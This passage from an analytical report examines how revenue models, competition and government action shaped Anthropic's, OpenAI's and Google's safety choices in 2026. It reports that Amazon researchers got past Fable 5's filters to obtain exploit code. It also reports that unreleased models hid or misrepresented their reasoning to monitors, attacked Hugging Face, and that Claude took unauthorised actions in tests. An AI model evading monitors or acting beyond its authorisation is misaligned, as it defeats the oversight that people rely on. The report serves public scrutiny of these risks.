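Companies that fall behind can also copy the leaders' habits, as Google did with its Green Lane. Anthropic gave much the same reason when, in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the main justification was a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all frontier developers do and one that slowed down would fall behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining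 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

The reasoning is sound if other developers are more careless. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because any developer that believes it is more careful can use it to justify going faster.

### The leaders in late 2026

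Google's caution did not keep it from the frontier for long. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Anthropic's best generally available model with models from OpenAI and Google. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Test | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
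| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3 | 79.5 | 81.5 |

Anthropic chose the tests, so these results may overstate its lead. But even on these tests, Google is ahead on one and close to OpenAI on the rest. Google resembles a careful developer that has another business, because its advertising income let it start late and still afford to compete.

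All three leaders are hybrids. IBM, which ranked first for transparency, is not a leader, and neither are the consumer-facing Meta and Midjourney. This is weak evidence that selling to both consumers and businesses helps a developer to lead. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are also hybrids but do not lead. Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index are hybrids, so three leaders picked at random would all be hybrids about 12% of the time. Causation may also run the other way, since a developer with an excellent model can sell it to anyone.

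The three leaders in capability also received the three highest safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, which is harder to reconcile with the selection argument. If competition simply rewarded recklessness, xAI ought to be ahead, since it failed the index and has a rich and determined owner. Success may help fund safety work, because a company with large revenues can employ hundreds of people to test its models. Competition may also have excluded everyone who thought such models too dangerous to build at an earlier stage, which the grades would not show because they compare only the remaining companies.

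Caution can help a developer recruit staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is part of Anthropic's race to the top on safety. He admits that the approach works best when Anthropic leads, although leading also speeds up the whole field.

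Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the hiring effect is real. But he points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so other companies may misjudge what attracts staff. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers the best safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade.

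### Who pays for the computing

Business customers and mass audiences both fund frontier models, but in different ways. The figures in Anthropic's prospectus imply that its 11,900 largest accounts brought in an average of about $2.1 million each in the first nine months of 2026, while its 40 million smaller customers brought in about $216 each. Most of the money comes from metered use, so a bank that doubles its use of Claude roughly doubles its bill, and Anthropic receives the extra income at the same time as it incurs the extra computing cost.

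Each question to a free chatbot costs the developer money and brings in nothing unless an advertiser pays or the user later subscribes. Investors have to cover the difference, as they did at OpenAI in 2025. But once advertisers pay, a mass audience can bring in far more than business contracts. Google's parent company earned about six times as much in 2022 as Anthropic would in a year at its average 2026 rate.

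The ways individuals and companies pay for models are becoming more alike. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for the first two weeks and then planned to charge subscribers for it through usage credits. A flat monthly fee is a poor way to pay for a model this expensive to run when computing power is scarce, so individuals started to pay for it much as companies do.

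Neither kind of income rewards a developer for waiting. Thompson writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars on leading models, which others soon copy and offer for little or nothing. If so, a developer can charge high prices only while its model is clearly better than the free ones, so it must keep building new models. Business buyers bargain hard, but often about price. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, in September 2026 Anthropic was refusing large discounts to companies that had used up the AI they had paid for, and OpenAI saw an opening to be more flexible.

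### The restricted release of Mythos

Business customers do make it easier for a developer to be cautious by restricting a model's release to selected, vetted customers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the model might be capable of powering cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences.

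According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model went to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used it to look for flaws in that software so they could repair them before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic says it had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws.

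A developer that needs $500 million a year from a new model could get it from fifty large companies paying $10 million each. It can check who those companies are, write rules into their contracts, and call them if something looks wrong. To earn the same amount from individual subscriptions at $20 a month, it would need about 2 million subscribers, and it could not check them all as carefully. An enterprise firm can therefore restrict a model and still sell it, while a firm that depends on subscriptions or advertising has to choose between releasing the model widely and earning almost nothing from it.

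Anthropic did not earn much from Mythos at first. It charged $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, but promised up to $100 million in free use. That is less than its average daily revenue over the first nine months of the year. Anthropic could afford to wait for Mythos to earn more mainly because companies kept buying its older models.

OpenAI leans towards consumers, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the firm also reserves unrestricted versions of its models with strong hacking abilities for vetted security researchers, governments and companies. Evidently, a firm with a large public audience can still restrict a release, at least if it also has business customers.

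Nine weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5's filters send risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to block some legitimate work. The price fell to $10 and $50.

The nine weeks gave defenders a head start, which benefited third parties. But the restricted release only delayed the wide sale of the model's other abilities. The restriction had narrowed by December, when Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations but sold the same underlying model, with filters, to anyone as Fable 5.2.

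### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's filters with prompts that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

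Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a model. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Anthropic later tested the method from Amazon's report on older and weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same exploit. This is good evidence that Amazon's report did not expose a new danger, though Anthropic has the most to gain from that conclusion. The tests do not show that the filters would withstand a more determined attack, and Anthropic itself says that no model's safeguards are likely to be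 perfect.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models. Everyone else got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

Anthropic made two kinds of concession. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious weaknesses, and its reports on misuse before publication. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate the severity of such weaknesses by how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the method helps, how easy it is to use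 and how easy it is to find.

The new filter probably added little protection, if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things. Early government testing matters more, because it may catch a serious fault before release. It also means officials will learn more about new models than the public does, and sooner.

Customers had little part in the outcome. A business partner found the weakness, much as PACCAR had noticed the prototype parts in Aurora's trucks, but a change came only when the government forced it. Investors may have mattered too. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which few people would want to buy if the government might switch off its models at any time.

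### Models that stay inside the company

By late 2026 the most capable models were not on sale to anyone. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

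The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But there are many sources, and part of the account is public. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

Both companies have debated whether to keep future models for internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, since criminals could not buy access to the models. But it would also remove nearly all the outside pressure described so far, because banks could not audit the models, users could not complain about them, and bystanders could not film them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports this.

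Internal models also weaken a central assumption of the selection argument, that a developer must release a model to benefit from it. A company can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so it could appear cautious to its customers while moving faster than its competitors. It would still need revenue to pay for computing, but selling older models or a filtered version of the unreleased one might be enough.

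Someone other than customers would have to watch such models. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with roughly an employee's access. He says Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants a law requiring them at every frontier developer, along with risk assessments before internal use.

### Slowing down alone or together

In the same essay, dated 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted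 in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic had already put caution ahead of some product work that autumn. It paused part of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions in security tests, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime.

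The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the training delay will make little difference to how soon dangerous models arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the group's median estimate as two to three days, which he considers slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Another measure in Amodei's essay has a larger effect in the same model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. If it continued this practice while AI took over more of that research, AI would become able to do all of it about two weeks later than otherwise. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends as law, would postpone that point by about two months.

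These estimates depend on an uncertain model of how AI research speeds up, and the group openly favours a pause. They also measure only one benefit of a delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous abilities arrive only two days later.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by the delay. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for something else anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim. That would require staff who are willing to speak out, which depends on the company's safety culture.

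A third reader, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance when others do so without Anthropic, then stopping alone would make things worse. This conclusion depends on the gap between the two chances, which Anthropic's leaders are poorly placed to estimate because they would be comparing themselves with their competitors.

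OpenAI proposed that all developers slow down together under shared limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested industry limits tied to a measure of model intelligence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on developers to agree how far AI may surpass people and to prove that their safeguards work before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits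 on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

A shared limit would work like the law in the numerical example, because no developer loses ground by waiting if they all wait. OpenAI and Anthropic have different customers but made similar proposals on the same day, which suggests that the race between them matters more here than who their customers are. Neither proposal binds any competitor yet.

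The two sides also disagree about how long a slowdown would have to last. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.
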